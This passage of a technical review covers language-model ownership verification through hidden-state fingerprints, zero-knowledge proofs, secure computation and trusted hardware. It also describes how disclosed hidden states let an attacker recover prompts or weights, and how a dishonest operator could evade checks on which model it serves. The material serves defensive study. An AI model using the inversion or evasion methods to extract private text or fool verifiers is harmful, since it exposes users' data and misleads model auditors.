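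Results differ on whether deeper layers are safer to disclose. For Llama-2-7B, Dong and colleagues recovered 53 percent of short texts exactly from layer 2, 32 percent from layer 16 and only 4 percent from the last layer. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also reports that early layers leak more. But Thomas and colleagues had almost no failures even at layer 26. This is probably because Dong's attack that uses the weights adjusts all the tokens together, which gets harder with depth, while Thomas's attack finds them one at a time. The information is still in the deeper layers, so disclosing a deeper layer is a poor way to protect a text.

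Output probabilities also leak information about the input. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that someone who sees probabilities for enough tokens can calculate the final hidden state up to an unknown linear transformation, and uses this to recover prompts. That transformation may stretch some directions more than others, so CKA scores computed from the recovered states wouldn't be reliable. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits alone predicted, better than chance, many details of an input that the query hadn't asked about.

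### Private probes and user data

None of these experiments involved an ownership check, and most checks disclose less than the experiments used. TrFP and probably REEF use one hidden state per text, while the token-by-token attacks need the state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues note that their proof also covers the last token's state alone, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

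However, one state is enough to confirm a guess about the text that produced it. An owner might publish its model's hidden states as evidence while keeping the probe texts secret. If the probes came from a public collection such as ToxiGen, anyone with the model's weights could run the whole collection through the model and look for matches. A thief could do this with its stolen copy, and if it had fine-tuned the copy only lightly, the closest match would probably still be the right one. Even a Gram matrix could expose the texts, because it gives the lengths of the hidden states and the angles between them. An owner who wants to reuse private probes should therefore keep their hidden states as secret as the texts.

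User data raises a more serious problem. An operator might offer hidden states from its normal traffic, perhaps to show that the model being examined is the one its customers use. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits such states is in effect handling the users' own words, and should have the same data-protection obligations. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's view that a model's weights are not personal data. That view concerned training data, not the states a model computes for each user. A verifier can avoid the problem by using only probes that contain no personal information.

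## Proving a match without showing the evidence

Two developers who won't show each other their models may still agree to show both to an expert. The expert can run any of the checks described above, including comparisons of weights, add control models and new probes, and then report only a verdict. This takes very little storage or computing time. Llama-2-7B takes up about 13 gigabytes, and one graphics processor can run 200 short texts through it within minutes.

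Courts already handle confidential source code in much the same way. A judge can issue a protective order that lets outside experts read the code on an isolated computer but forbids them from sharing it with the company that hired them.

Both sides have to trust the expert's honesty and computer security. Xu and Sheng suggest a permanent escrow agent for refusal vectors. Developers would deposit their fingerprints with the agent, who would compare them in a dispute and issue a binding verdict. A thief who broke in would get only a few thousand numbers per model instead of the weights. But the paper acknowledges that the agent would be a single point of failure. An agent who holds only vectors also can't tell whether they came from the models the developers actually run.

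### Proving that a model contains a planted signature

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a computation on secret data gave a stated result. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that such a proof needs. An honest prover can convince an honest checker of any true statement, a dishonest prover can't convince the checker of a false one, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

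In 2023 *ZKROWNN* applied this to DeepSigns, which hides a message in the average activations of an image classifier. The owner of the source model is the prover. The suspect model's weights and the allowed share of wrong bits are public. The owner keeps the probe images, the table A, the message and the choice of layer secret. The proof covers the whole DeepSigns reading procedure: running the suspect model up to the chosen layer, averaging the activations, multiplying by A and counting the wrong bits. ZKROWNN also applies the sigmoid function to the results of the multiplication and reads values of at least 0.5 as 1s.

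The owner must first express all this as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of equations that use only addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Neural networks use fractions, so ZKROWNN multiplies them by a large factor and drops any fraction that remains. It also replaces the sigmoid, which contains an exponential, with a ninth-degree polynomial. This looks unnecessary, because a sigmoid's output is at least 0.5 exactly when its input is at least zero, so the circuit could check the input's sign directly. In separate benchmarks, the sigmoid needed about 455,000 equations and the threshold check about 9,000.

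Next, a trusted third party or the checker generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. Anyone who kept the random numbers from this step could forge proofs. The owner then runs the circuit on the secret data and publishes the proof, which anyone with the verification key can check. ZKROWNN's developers tried this with 32-bit messages on two small networks, using a desktop computer:

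| | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Fully connected | Convolutional |
| Weights in the first layer | 401,408 | 864 |
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Proving time | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Proof size | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Verification time | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Verification key | 16 megabytes | 35 kilobytes |

In both networks the message was in the first hidden layer, so the circuit had to cover only that layer's computation. By comparison, running Llama-2-7B up to layer 18 involves about 3.6 billion weights. Jandali and colleagues, two of whom helped develop ZKROWNN, say its components could extend to large language models, but they don't report testing this.

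ZKROWNN also assumes that the owner follows the protocol. This matters because the proof would hide a doctored table. In the DeepSigns example earlier, reversing the sign of every number in the last two columns of A would make the unrelated model match the message perfectly. The circuit therefore has to check the secret inputs against a dated commitment.

### Proofs for language models

Proofs have since reached much larger models. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on checking which model a service runs, reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, takes over 803 seconds for a single prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), on the same problem, lists 986 seconds for committing and 803 seconds for validation with Llama-2-13B. The 803 seconds are probably the time to generate a proof, and the prover probably has to commit to the weights only once. At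 803 seconds each, separate proofs for 200 probe texts would take about 45 hours.

*TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) reduces the time and memory needed for proofs by changing the model first. It sets half of the weights to zero, which removes equations from the circuit, and adjusts the rest to narrow the range of the activations, which shrinks the tables that the circuit uses for nonlinear functions. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, this cut the proving time from 564 to 307 seconds and the memory from 120 to 40 gigabytes, while accuracy inside the circuit fell from 67.9 to 67.2 percent. The researchers split a small vision transformer into 24 parts, which still needed 869 seconds and 357 gigabytes on average. zkLLM's proof system is designed for transformers and graphics processors, which let it handle a far larger model in a similar time with 23 gigabytes.

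Other researchers have worked on proving how a model was trained instead of how it was run. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs of training for large language models. A practical proof of training would help a developer in Upstage's position.

ZKROWNN reads a planted signature and zkLLM proves that an output is correct, so neither proves that two language models have similar hidden states. Adding CKA to a proof of the model's computation should be cheap, though. For 200 texts of 20 tokens each, running Llama-2-7B up to layer 18 takes about 15 trillion multiplications, while computing the Gram matrix takes about 82 million. The circuit can also avoid the division and square root in the CKA formula, because a score of at least t is the same as

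HSIC(X, Y)² ≥ t² · HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y).

A more basic difficulty is that the prover has to know all the secret data, and when both models are closed, neither developer does. The method fits cases in which one side's evidence can be public. For example, an operator could use it to prove that its closed model has a low score against an open one.

### Publishing a fingerprint with a proof

*HuRef* (2023) avoids this difficulty by having each developer publish a fingerprint of its own model. The fingerprint starts from combinations of weights that survive attempts to disguise them. Like SELF, HuRef uses the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of the query and key matrices, because disguising them with an invertible matrix C leaves the product unchanged:

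(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

HuRef also multiplies this product on both sides by X̂, a table of the numbers that represent selected tokens at the model's input:

M = X̂ W_Q W_Kᵀ X̂ᵀ.

Reordering the hidden state changes X̂ and the weights in opposite ways, so M stays the same. Two similar tables cover the other attention weights and the MLP. The ICS score compares these tables between models.

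Publishing the tables would disclose exact combinations of a developer's weights. Under HuRef, the developer instead feeds the tables into a separate network that turns them into an image, which people can compare by eye with the images of other models. To stop a developer from publishing the image of one model while serving another, HuRef requires the developer to commit to its weights and provide two kinds of proof, one that the image came from the committed weights and one that the answers customers receive came from the same weights. For a dispute between two developers, HuRef also provides a proof of the ICS score.

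Nobody has to trust an expert under this scheme, but the proofs only guarantee that the developer computed the fingerprint correctly. They don't make the fingerprint a better test of descent, and ICS misses some heavily retrained derivatives. The image also stays public, so it could expose an undisclosed base model, just as a released Gram matrix could.

Xu and Sheng propose a similar scheme for the refusal vector v. The developer takes a fixed set of up to 512 random directions and, for each direction r, records a 1 if r · v is at least zero and a 0 otherwise. Two vectors at an angle θ differ in about θ/π of their bits. With 512 directions, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees) differ in about 74 bits, while unrelated vectors differ in about 256. The developer publishes the bits with a zero-knowledge proof that they came from its private weights.

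The paper also discusses publishing such a hash without a proof. This would take almost no computation, but an attacker could construct a vector that gives misleading bits, and a dishonest developer could publish someone else's hash.

It is doubtful that Xu and Sheng's proof would need a smaller circuit than HuRef's, though they expect it to because their hash is simpler to compute than HuRef's image. HuRef's tables require only the weights, whereas a refusal vector requires running the model on many prompts. Xu and Sheng used about 10,000 prompts and found that 500 would be enough. At zkLLM's speed, 500 separate proofs would take more than four days. Xu and Sheng describe all their routes to public verification, including the escrow agent, as theoretical.

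### Computing CKA jointly

When both models are closed, the developers can use secure multi-party computation to compute the score together without combining their data in one place. Each side can run its own model on the agreed probes, compute the centred Gram matrix and scale it so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. CKA is then the sum of the products of matching entries, so the two sides need only a way to multiply their numbers without showing them to each other.

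Say the owner holds 7 and the operator holds 5. A helper, who sees neither number, gives the owner a random 3 and the operator a random 4. The helper also splits their product, 12, into 20 for the owner and −8 for the operator. The two sides then proceed as follows:

- The owner sends 7 − 3 = 4, and the operator sends 5 − 4 = 1.
- The owner computes 3 × 1 + 20 = 23.
- The operator computes 4 × 5 − 8 = 12.

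The results add up to 35, which is 7 × 5, although neither side has seen the other's number. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a large maximum, so the numbers the two sides exchange look random.

A Gram matrix for 200 probes has 20,100 distinct entries. At eight bytes each, each side would send about 160 kilobytes, then add up its own results. A garbled circuit, another technique for computing on hidden values, could compare the combined total with the threshold and reveal only the verdict. This protocol is an unmeasured illustration, but it should be far easier than running a whole neural network on hidden data, the problem Jandali and colleagues review. The COINN system ran image networks more than 100 layers deep this way.

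Hiding the probes as well would be much more expensive. The operator would have to run its model on encrypted texts using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) roughly estimates the cost for a language model at about $5,000 per token, based on the price of ordinary processors. At that rate, 200 texts of 20 tokens each would cost $20 million.

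Joint computation also makes it easier to cheat, because an operator could enter the Gram matrix of an unrelated public model and nobody else would see it. Maheri and colleagues point out that most such protocols assume that the parties follow the rules. Without that assumption, each side would need a zero-knowledge proof of its model's computation to show that its matrix came from a committed model.

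### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the rest of the computer can't read or alter. Two developers could send encrypted models to such a processor, together with a program that compares them and outputs only the verdict. Before releasing the decryption keys, they would ask the processor for a remote attestation. According to Boniardi and colleagues, the processor produces this by measuring the program it is running and signing the measurement with a key derived from a secret the manufacturer built in.

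In *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), the hardware signs a proof of execution. The signature covers the program, its input, its output and a fresh challenge from the checker, so an operator can't present an old result as a new one. The model's provider can also limit how often the model runs, which makes the model harder to reconstruct through repeated queries. An ownership check could use the same limit to allow one comparison per dispute.

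VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 percent, to the running time of an image classifier on a microcontroller. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much time VECODI would add for a language model on a large graphics processor. The developers must also trust the processor's manufacturer and the comparison program. VECODI's threat model excludes physical attacks, including attempts to infer secrets from side effects such as power use. Whoever has the machine is best placed to try these attacks, so a neutral party should host it.

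### Checking which model customers use

A correct comparison doesn't help if the operator submits a different model from the one it serves to customers. Researchers have studied a closely related problem, where a company rents out an open model but may secretly run a cheaper one. Their solutions use compact records of hidden states.

TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, relies on the largest activations in the hidden states, which rounding affects least. An ordinary hash of the hidden states wouldn't work, because different processors round numbers slightly differently, and even the smallest difference changes the whole hash. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the final hidden state and finds a polynomial that lets the checker calculate each activation's value from its position. Storing the polynomial takes 258 bytes, while the hidden states for all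 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

The checker runs the same model on the prompt and reply, finds the largest activations and compares them with the polynomial's values. A computer stores each value as a power of two (the exponent) and a set of digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents agree. Ong and colleagues tested this with several models, processors and hidden instructions:

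| Situation | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different processors or software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The paper reports no errors of either kind. The researchers chose the limits after studying some of the same measurements, but the gaps are so wide that this probably matters little for the cases in the table. Slightly fine-tuned models would be harder to detect, and lower numerical precision left only a small margin. For Llama-2-13B, making a record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds.

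SVIP, a method by Sun and colleagues, lets customers check which model a provider used without running the large model themselves. A platform first trains two small networks on the specified model's hidden states. The provider uses one to compress the hidden states for each prompt into about 1,024 numbers, or 4 kilobytes. The customer uses the other to predict something about the prompt from these numbers, such as which words it contains. If the provider used a different model, the prediction should be wrong.

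In the first version, a provider could skip the language model and search for numbers that produced the right prediction. This attack worked 99.9 percent of the time, so Sun and colleagues added a secret that the platform withholds from the provider. Ong and colleagues object that a provider could get the secret by signing up as a customer.

Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged an honest provider for 3.49 percent of prompts on average and accepted smaller substitutes for fewer than 3 percent. For one of these models, a classifier they trained on only the output text had error rates of 36 and 59 percent. They calculate that using 30 prompts would bring both of SVIP's error rates below 1 in 100,000 if its per-prompt rates were under 5 percent. The calculation treats the prompts as independent, but a substitute that closely resembles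 the specified model might pass on most of them.

Neither method can show that one model descends from another, because both test only whether two models are the same. They could still help an expert check the weights an operator has handed over. If the operator's service had kept TOPLOC records, the expert could rerun some customers' requests and check that the weights reproduce the records. The records contain activations from the final layer, so the operator would want to show them only to the expert.

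A guilty operator could get round this by serving a copied model and running its replies through an innocent one to make the records. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can use the same method to pass off a cheap model's replies as the promised model's. The expert would therefore also have to check whether the innocent model was likely to have written the operator's replies.

### What the public statement gives away

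A zero-knowledge proof protects only its secret inputs. The statement, the circuit and the verification key are public, and they can leak information. For example, *ZKROWNN* treats the choice of layer as secret, but its verification key grows with the number of public weights in the circuit. In both test networks, the key's size works out to about 40 bytes per weight in the first layer. Anyone who knew the architecture could infer that the message was in the first hidden layer.

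Maheri and colleagues found a similar leak in TeleSparse. Setting weights to zero removes equations from the circuit and shrinks the verification key, so a checker can estimate the share of weights the prover removed. Their privacy theorem therefore allows the checker to learn this share. They consider the leak very unlikely to matter, but suggest hiding the share with dummy equations, which would slow down the proofs. The leak could matter more in an ownership dispute, because pruning is a common way to derive one model from another.

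TeleSparse also assumes that the model's architecture is public. That is reasonable for open models, but a proof about a closed language model could reveal its number of layers and its width, which OpenAI wanted to keep secret for two of its models.

In the extreme case, the statement being proved determines the secret completely. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, which is about proving that secret software meets a public specification. They leave open the problem of choosing safe specifications. The two-by-two linear layer in the previous section is a simple example. If an operator proved that its secret weights gave the two outputs listed there, the proof would reveal nothing beyond the statement, but anyone could calculate the weights from the statement alone.

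Proving exact CKA scores against tables that the claimant chooses would allow the attack on hidden-state distances described in the previous section. The public statement should therefore give only the verdict and refer to the claimant's committed model.

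## How much disclosure a reliable check needs

An operator who can't wait for practical zero-knowledge proofs of large language models has to reveal some numbers to a verifier. The operator will want to reveal as few as possible, but the verifier needs enough to reach a reliable verdict.

Tang and colleagues worked out the size of one model's fingerprint under six methods. They wanted to estimate the storage needed for a registry of many models, but the sizes also give a first idea of how much an operator would disclose. The table below uses their sizes for Llama-2-7B and adds a Gram matrix, the activations for the numbering test of Zhu and colleagues, and the full weights at two bytes each. The accuracy figures come from the tests described earlier, which mostly used other models.

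| What the operator hands over | Method | Size | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to ten concepts | CREF | 8 kB | 100% | 2.1% |
| Sizes of changes between layers | TrFP | 77 kB | 100% | 100% |
| Gram matrix for 200 probes | CKA | 80 kB | As REEF | As REEF |
| Changes in attention | AttnDiff | 737 kB | 100% | 28.6% |
| Hidden states for 200 probes | REEF | 3.3 MB | 100% | 0% |
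| Combinations of weights | ICS | 403 MB | 93.9% | 100% |
| Activations of every MLP unit for 4,096 tokens | Numbering test | 2.9 GB | All 69 | p-values spread as chance predicts |
| All weights | PCS, or any other method | 13.5 GB | 91.7% (PCS) | 100% (PCS) |

REEF needs 200 hidden states of 4,096 activations each, or about 3.3 MB at four bytes per activation. TrFP needs three numbers per layer for each probe, or 19,200 numbers for 32 layers and 200 probes. The numbering test needs far more data. With 32 layers of 11,008 MLP units, one sequence of 4,096 tokens gives 1.44 billion activations, or 2.9 GB at two bytes each. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many sequences they used. Their gate-and-up test needs two activations per unit, which doubles the size.

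A larger fingerprint doesn't make a better check. TrFP's fingerprint is 43 times smaller than REEF's but separated the models far better, while CREF's is even smaller and did almost as badly as REEF's. The size of TrFP's fingerprint also depends little on the size of the model. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, TrFP would need only 146 kB, while PCS would need 4.2 terabytes.

A third of TrFP's fingerprint, δ, is redundant because a recipient can calculate it, up to a single scaling factor, from ρ, the relative size of each layer's change. Without δ, the fingerprint shrinks to 51 kB, and Tang and colleagues still classified every pair correctly. Average scores fell from 0.88 to 0.84 for quantized derivatives and from 0.81 to 0.77 for merged ones.

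### Small disclosures can do more harm than large ones

The size of a disclosure is an even worse measure of the harm it can do. A Gram matrix is 41 times smaller than the hidden states it comes from, but it hides only how the states are rotated. The most sensitive facts can also be tiny, as each of the model widths that OpenAI wanted to keep secret would fit into two bytes. A REEF file reveals the width because it has one column per activation. TrFP's fingerprint doesn't reveal the width, but it does reveal the number of layers. A 200-by-200 Gram matrix reveals neither if the model is wider than 200.

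Disclosing ICS's 403 MB is riskier than their place in the table suggests. They consist of six matrices of exact combinations of weights, each covering 4,096 rare tokens. Llama-2-7B is also 4,096 activations wide, so anyone who knew those tokens' input embeddings could probably calculate the product of the query and key matrices in the last two layers. If the operator fine-tuned an open model, those embeddings may be almost the same as the public ones.

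The gate-and-up test has a similar problem. The gate activations for 4,096 tokens equal GX, where G is the layer's gate weights and X is the layer's unknown input. If the inputs are linearly independent, the recipient learns G up to one unknown 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The up activations reveal the up weights, subject to the same unknown matrix. Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of OpenAI's models in much the same form.

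This test could probably work with far less data. Zhu and colleagues combined the results of all 32 layers, but single layers were often decisive. In their comparison of the pruned model Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B with Llama-2-7B, each of the 32 layers matched its counterpart with a value below 10⁻⁹⁰. The test could also use fewer tokens. With 200 independent tokens, the best chance match among 11,008 unrelated units would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and the units of a lightly fine-tuned copy should match much more closely. One layer and 200 tokens would take up 8.8 MB instead of 5.8 GB and reveal at most 200 of the layer's 4,096 input directions. This is a rough calculation that should be tested before anyone relies on it.

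Checking a single layer could also miss partial copying. StripedHyena-Nous-7B reuses some parts of Mistral-7B. In its first layer, the attention query weights matched Mistral's with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, but the MLP's up-projection weights gave 0.72, as unrelated weights would, so a verifier who looked only at that MLP would have found no sign of copying.

### How many probes are enough

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP with different numbers of probes on five text collections. They compared the source model, Qwen2.5-14B, with its instruction-tuned version and six unrelated models. The scores fluctuated noticeably with 10 to 20 probes, but with 100 to 200 they were already close to the scores for 1,000. REEF needed slightly more probes, partly because of the bias in ordinary CKA.

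TrFP's score is an average over probes, so its random error should shrink roughly with the square root of their number. Increasing the probes from 200 to 1,000 would cut the error by about 55 percent but disclose five times as much. Related and unrelated models scored so far apart in the main test that a smaller error would rarely change the verdict. For most operators, reducing the probes from 200 to 100 looks like a better choice, since it halves the disclosure and raises the error by about 40 percent, though a close case might still justify using more probes.

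How much data an extra probe adds depends on what the operator releases. For Llama-2-7B, each probe adds 384 bytes to a TrFP fingerprint and 16 kB to a REEF file. A Gram matrix grows with the square of the number of probes, from 20 kB for 100 probes to 2 MB for 1,000, because each new probe adds an inner product with every earlier one.

An average stays the same size however many prompts go into it. Xu and Sheng's refusal vector has one number for each activation in the hidden state, whether they average over 500 prompts or 10,000. If only the final verdict leaves the expert's computer, extra probes likewise make the check more reliable without adding to the disclosure.

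The numbering test also reduces disagreement over who picks the probes. Its p-value is valid for any inputs chosen without regard to the result, and Zhu and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary. With random tokens, neither side has to write suitable texts or suspect the other of picking unfair ones.

### CREDIT adds noise to embeddings

An operator can also add noise to the numbers before releasing them. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, study this for a company that sells access to a model's embeddings and wants to recognise copies that customers train on them. The company adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an embedding. To check a suspect, it runs a set of test inputs through its own model and the suspect model, then estimates the mutual information between their embeddings. Mutual information measures how much knowing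 one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero when the two are independent.

The noise puts a ceiling on this measure. For n inputs, the mutual information between the noisy embeddings and those of any other model is at most

β = nΔ² / (2σ²),

where Δ is the largest distance between the embeddings of two neighbouring inputs. If Δ were 1, noise of 0.27 would cap the mutual information at 6.9 nats (about 10 bits) per input. The owner then sets a threshold below the ceiling:

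τ = β[1 − ρ exp(−Qβ / (ηd|V|))].

Here Q is the assumed number of queries the thief made, d is the number of dimensions, |V| is the number of test inputs, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. A suspect model that scores above τ counts as a copy.

The ceiling applies to both copies and independent models, so telling them apart depends on the error bounds. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2|V|τ²/C²), provided the estimates for independent models average about zero. The bound on the chance of missing a copy has the same form, with τ replaced by the distance between τ and the copy's true mutual information. The constant C is 2(2k + 1) ln|V|, where k is a setting of the estimator.

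These guarantees are much weaker than they sound. Shen and colleagues used 1,000 test inputs, and the lowest value of k they tried was 3, which makes C about 97. In one experiment, the copies had a mutual information of 2.29. With a threshold halfway between zero and 2.29, the formulas guarantee only that the rates of false alarms and missed copies are each at most 76 percent. Guaranteeing that both are below 1 percent would take about 38,000 test inputs, but the test set of CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the paper, has only 10,000 images.

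CREDIT did far better in practice than its guarantees require. On CIFAR-10 it separated copies from independent models perfectly for four network designs, while four earlier methods had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.80. It still separated them perfectly when the thief sacrificed some accuracy to make the copy look less like the original. The noise lowered the honest customer's accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points on eight image classifiers and by up to 4 points on a small enzyme dataset, though some protein models became slightly more accurate. Shen and colleagues found noise between 0.25 and 0.45 acceptable and chose 0.27.

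The only language model in these tests was Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The result may not carry over to modern language models, because CREDIT relies on independent models having almost no mutual information. Shen and colleagues measured about 0.05 for an independent model. The unrelated language models that Tang and colleagues studied arrange texts so similarly that their mutual information is probably much higher.

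A recipient can reduce the noise by requesting the same embedding many times and averaging the results. Shen and colleagues tested this for a thief copying a model with a fixed budget of queries. Requesting each embedding twice cut the copy's accuracy from 73 to 51 percent, and requesting each ten times cut it to 17 percent, because the thief saw fewer different inputs. But in an ownership dispute, the recipient may want the exact hidden states of just 200 probes, and averaging would work well for that. The operator should therefore add the noise once, store the result and give the same numbers to everyone who asks.

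### What noise does to a CKA score

A small calculation shows how noise would affect a hidden-state check. Suppose that two models are identical, and that their hidden states vary equally in 20 of 4,096 directions and not at all in the others. Each operator adds independent noise in all 4,096 directions, with a standard deviation of σ times the signal's in each of the 20. With many probes, debiased CKA is

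20 / [20(1 + σ²)² + 4,076σ⁴].

The numerator is the variation the two models share. The denominator also includes noise, because each of the 4,076 directions without signal adds σ⁴.

The table shows the result for the identical models and for two unrelated models that would score 0.69 without noise, which is the average Tang and colleagues found. It also shows ordinary CKA with 200 probes for the identical models and for two models with nothing in common. All values are illustrative, not measured.

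| Noise (σ) | Debiased, identical | Debiased, unrelated but similar | Ordinary, identical | Ordinary, nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Noise of 0.5 has about 50 times the total variance of the signal because it covers so many directions. With debiased CKA, a threshold of 0.5 would then miss an exact copy. A verifier who knew the noise level could lower the threshold, but the copy would score only about 0.02 higher than the unrelated model, roughly three times the random variation expected with 200 probes.

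Ordinary CKA errs in the opposite direction. Noise enlarges the diagonal entries that already inflate the scores of unrelated models, so all models look alike. If an innocent operator added noise to protect its model, the model could score 0.95.

The same noise would do little to keep the probe texts secret. Someone with the model's weights could compute the true hidden states of 10,000 candidate texts and pick the text whose state is closest to a released one. If the signal is normally distributed, they would find the right text at least 98 percent of the time, even with noise of 0.5. Only 20 of the 4,096 directions matter, and this person can ignore the other 4,076, so noise in those ruins the check without hiding the texts from them. If each operator reduced its states to the 20 directions before adding the same noise, debiased CKA would be 0.64 instead of 0.07, and the texts would be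 equally exposed.

### Rounding and hashing

Light rounding barely lowers the scores, since the reordered copies still scored nearly perfectly in 16-bit arithmetic. Quantization has a larger effect because it rounds the weights, which changes the computation at every layer.

Xu and Sheng's hash of the refusal vector rounds much more coarsely, keeping only a few hundred signs. They rescale the share of matching bits so that unrelated vectors score about 0 and identical vectors score 1.

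Closely related models were still recognisable from their hashes. A quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B and a version with an added adapter had a cosine similarity of 0.95 and a hash score of 0.78. SparseLlama, a pruned and more distant relative, had cosine similarities of 0.29 to 0.34 with other derivatives of the same model, far above the maximum of 0.03 for unrelated models. But its hash scores were only 0.08 to 0.16, and one unrelated pair scored 0.13, so no hash-score threshold separates all the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

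The paper gives the hash length as 512 bits, but all the hash scores for these pairs are multiples of 1/64, as a 128-bit hash would produce. A 512-bit hash would have steps of 1/256 and half as much random variation. The paper also reports that hashes matched all 76 derivatives to the right base model, but that test may have used the full vectors, because the average lead reported for merged models, 0.796, is higher than any hash score listed for a merged model.

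A longer hash makes the check more reliable but reveals more about the secret vector. Anyone who knows the random directions can reverse each one whose bit is 0 and add them all up, which gives a vector pointing roughly the same way as the secret one. Xu and Sheng don't measure this leak, but it is easy to calculate for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The second column below shows how far a pruned relative with a true cosine similarity of 0.295 would stand out from unrelated models.

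| Length of hash | Expected score of the pruned relative, in standard deviations above zero | Cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| 512 bits | 4.3 | 0.27 |
| 2,048 bits | 8.6 | 0.49 |

Disclosing 512 bits looks like a sensible compromise for most disputes. It should be enough to distinguish even this pruned model from a typical unrelated one, and it leaves most of the vector unknown.

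### Measuring leakage and accuracy together

None of these studies used the same language models to measure both how well a set of hidden states verifies ownership and how much it reveals. CREDIT comes closest, reporting how well the owner detects copies and how accurate some of the copies are. But it doesn't show how the copies' accuracy changes with the noise, so we can't tell how much protection the owner gains when noise makes the model less accurate for customers.

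Zhang and colleagues tested their ownership check, REEF, at layer 18 of Llama-2-7B, and Dong and colleagues tested text recovery at nearby layer 16. But the text recovery attack had the hidden states of every token, while REEF probably uses one per text, so the two results involve different amounts of disclosure.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the derivatives of Llama-2-7B and descriptions of the attacks are public. Researchers could release hidden states with different numbers of probes and amounts of noise, then run both an ownership check and a text-recovery attack on each release. Attacking 200 probes would take about seven hours at the two minutes per text that Thomas and colleagues usually needed.
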